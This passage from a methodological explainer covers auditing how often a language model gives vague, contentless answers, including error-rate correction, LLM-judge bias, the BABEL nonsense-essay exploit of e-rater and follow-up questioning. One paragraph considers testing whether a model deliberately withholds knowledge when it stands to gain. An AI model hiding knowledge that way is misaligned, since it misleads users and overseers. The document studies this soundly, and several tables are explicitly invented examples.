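√( F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² N(1 − N)/m₀ + T² P(1 − P)/m₁ ) / (P + N − 1)

Here F is the flagged rate, T the corrected rate, P the true positive rate and N the true negative rate. The detector ran on n unlabelled answers, and its error rates come from m₁ contentless answers and m₀ sound ones. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 19%. The adjustments hardly change this interval.

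Running the detector on an unlimited number of answers would shrink the margin only from 4.9 points to 4.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled answers. More than half of it comes from the true negative rate, since sound answers are so common that a small change in the share of them wrongly flagged has a large effect. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate in that example is 0%, so the interval can't extend below the estimate. The audit needed 350 labels for an interval about 10 points wide.

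The experts' labels also provide an estimate of their own, and a method called PPI++ combines labels and flags:

combined rate = experts' rate + λ × (flagged rate without labels − flagged rate with labels)

where λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, about 0.5 here.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | 18.0% | 16% to 20% |
| Flagged rate, corrected | 13.9% | 9% to 19% |
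| PPI++, with the second half of the labels | 14.1% | 11% to 17% |
| All 700 expert labels, no detector | 14.3% | 12% to 17% |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the likely true rate. The experts' labels alone estimate the overall rate as well as any other method, so the team didn't need a detector for that. The detector is useful for finding contentless answers to study and for repeating the audit next month without 700 new labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still holds when the share of contentless answers changes, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same.

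All of these estimates assume that the experts' verdicts are correct. If two teams of experts disagree as much as Shaib and colleagues' editors did, they will get different rates, and none of the intervals in the table account for that difference.

Each of the 2,000 answers should also be to a different question. If several share a question, the answers are not independent and the interval will be too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval for the corrected rate, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times and redrew the two error rates each time. The team could do the same, resampling whole questions instead of papers.

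### When the detector is worse on some topics

An average error rate can hide large differences between topics. Suppose the detector flags 18% of answers on each of three topics.

| Topic | Contentless answers caught | Sound answers passed | Corrected rate | Flagged answers that are contentless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 80% | 92% | 14% | 62% |
| Medicine | 50% | 92% | 24% | 66% |
| Law | 80% | 85% | 5% | 21% |

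The model is nearly five times as likely to give a contentless answer about medicine as about law, although the detector flags the same share of answers on both topics. If the detector passed only 80% of sound answers on a topic, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that the error rates are wrong or too uncertain to use.

The audit is too small to reveal such differences between topics. With five topics, the second half has about ten contentless answers on each, and catching eight of ten is compatible with a true positive rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The team can report the overall rate but needs many more labels before it ranks the topics.

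Comparing two models has the same difficulty, because a detector may be more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, as correct or incorrect. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

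Fiedler traces this to Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The correction formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies any error. That judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but made its lead about three times too large. The invented detector's J of 0.72 is comfortably high, but anyone using it to compare two models should measure J separately for each.

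A flagged rate near zero does not show that the true rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about 20% of known kinds of defect in customer-service style transactions. In one set it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. The paper estimates that if such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be very roughly 29% to 56%.

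### What happened with nonsense essays

Automated essay scoring had a similar weakness, which was exposed and later repaired. In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into a grammatical but nonsensical essay. One essay begins "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." They submitted its essays to e-rater, the scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), through a practice site for the GRE, a US graduate admission test.

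In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports that 16 of 38 essays got the top score of 6 and none got less than 4. These figures leave out a twentieth pair of essays. According to the score records in Perelman's *BABEL Generator*, one essay in that pair received a 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

The program worked because e-rater measured features that usually accompany good writing, such as rare words and long paragraphs, but not whether the writing made sense. Length mattered too, since 14 of the 16 top essays had between 950 and 999 words.

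ETS responded by building a detector. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays and trained a classifier on most of them, along with essays by real test-takers. The classifier then sorted 41,260 other essays without error. This was an easy test, because BABEL's vocabulary was so strange that its word-rarity scores did not overlap with the test-takers'.

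Cahill and colleagues also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests. They report 76 flagged essays in their abstract, but that figure covers only one of the five tasks, and their detailed results add up to 90. Human raters had given all but one of the 90 the lowest mark or judged them unscorable. The detector therefore almost never flags a competent writer's essay, but we can't tell from these essays how much nonsense it misses, because nobody had labelled the rest for nonsense.

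Perelman calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, since nobody can run BABEL in an exam hall. Students can still memorise rare words and pad their essays, and he expects the detector to miss this. Cahill and colleagues concede that essays that are only partly nonsense may be harder to identify. Without the detector, the updated e-rater still gave many BABEL essays a 4 or 5.

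They tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between the words of an essay. It separated BABEL essays from student essays well on four tasks and poorly on the fifth, a comparison of two sources. It would not help detect contentless answers, because their words are related in meaning, as "engineering", "environmental" and "collapse" are.

The audit should test the detector on kinds of empty answers that were not used to develop it. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025), in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, raise the same concern about detectors of AI-written essays, which may be applied to text from models outside their training data. A detector set up using one model's vague answers should be retested whenever the model changes.

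### Asking a follow-up question

Once experts have confirmed that a flagged answer is contentless, the team can ask the model for what was missing. After the interplay answer, the team could ask for a concrete detail ("Name one physical process that destroyed the bridge"), a commitment ("Which single cause mattered most?") or an example ("Describe one thing witnesses saw that supports your explanation"). The team should make each request in a separate copy of the conversation, so that one reply can't influence the next, and repeat each request several times to see whether the content stays the same.

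The wording of a follow-up question should not supply the answer. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot ask survey respondents follow-up questions in an experiment with 1,800 people. Answers became more detailed and informative, though the respondents' experience was slightly worse. But when the chatbot asked people to confirm its interpretation of their answer, some agreed with wrong interpretations. A model asked "Was it torsional flutter?" may likewise just say yes.

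The results below are invented, for 100 contentless answers and a request for one concrete detail.

| Reply to the follow-up | Answers | What it suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detail | 55 | The model could produce the fact | Why it left the fact out |
| Wrong detail | 25 | It lacks the fact or can't recall it reliably | Whether the request pushed it to guess |
| Another general statement | 15 | Asking directly is not enough | Missing knowledge or a strong habit |
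| "I don't know" | 5 | It probably lacks the fact | Why it didn't abstain at first |

Some correct details will be lucky guesses, especially where a question has only a few plausible answers. To test how readily the model invents details, the team can include questions about bridges that never existed, for which any specific cause is false. A multiple-choice version may help with the 15 answers that stayed general. A model that picks flutter every time, whatever the order of the options, has some knowledge that it left out of its written answer.

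A correct detail doesn't show whether a model's vagueness is a learned habit or deliberate withholding. A habit should appear across unrelated subjects, including ones where vagueness gives the model no advantage, and a plain instruction to be specific should reduce it. Tracing the habit to training requires more evidence, such as a comparison of the model before and after preference training.

To show that a model is withholding information, the team would need evidence that its vagueness depends on what it stands to gain or lose. The team could ask the same questions under two sets of instructions, one of which gives the model a reason to hide what it knows, and check whether the answers become vaguer only under those instructions. Even then, the model might be reacting to the unusual instructions. A follow-up question alone can't distinguish withholding from a habit of answering vaguely,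 because in either case the model may state the fact when asked directly.

The follow-up should not change the audit's rate. If the model explains flutter only when asked twice, its first answer was still contentless, and most users will not ask twice.

### Judging someone else's audit

A reader who sees a headline such as "only 6% of answers are contentless" can check several things before relying on it:

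1. The denominator. The 14% in the audit excludes abstentions and similar replies, and the same answers make up about 12.5% of all 3,000 replies.
2. The standard. The report should describe the imagined asker and print the counts behind any agreement score.
3. The labelled answers. Experts should have labelled a random sample, and the team should have tested the detector on answers it did not use for setting the cut-off.
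4. The correction. Fiedler recommends stating whether a rate is raw or corrected, and giving both of the judge's success rates and J, with intervals.
5. Comparisons. A claim that one model is less vague than another needs labels for both models, on the same questions.

The reader should also check whether false specificity rose as vagueness fell, because answers often become less accurate as they become more detailed. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) improves accuracy by making uncertain claims less specific. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to include more or less detail on request, and its looser settings produce more facts but lower accuracy. Even at the strictest setting, only 23.6% of the outputs contained nothing but verified facts. A developer who pushes a model towards more detail should expect some of the new detail to be wrong.

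An audit that reports only the contentless rate would miss this. In the last invented example, a developer retrains a model and sorts every reply into one of four groups.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has content and is accurate | 66% | 67% |
| Has content but is wrong | 10% | 17% |
| Contentless | 14% | 6% |
| Abstention | 10% | 10% |

The developer could truthfully announce that contentless answers have fallen by more than half. But accurate answers rose by only one point and wrong ones by seven, so the contentless answers that disappeared were mostly replaced by answers that mislead users.
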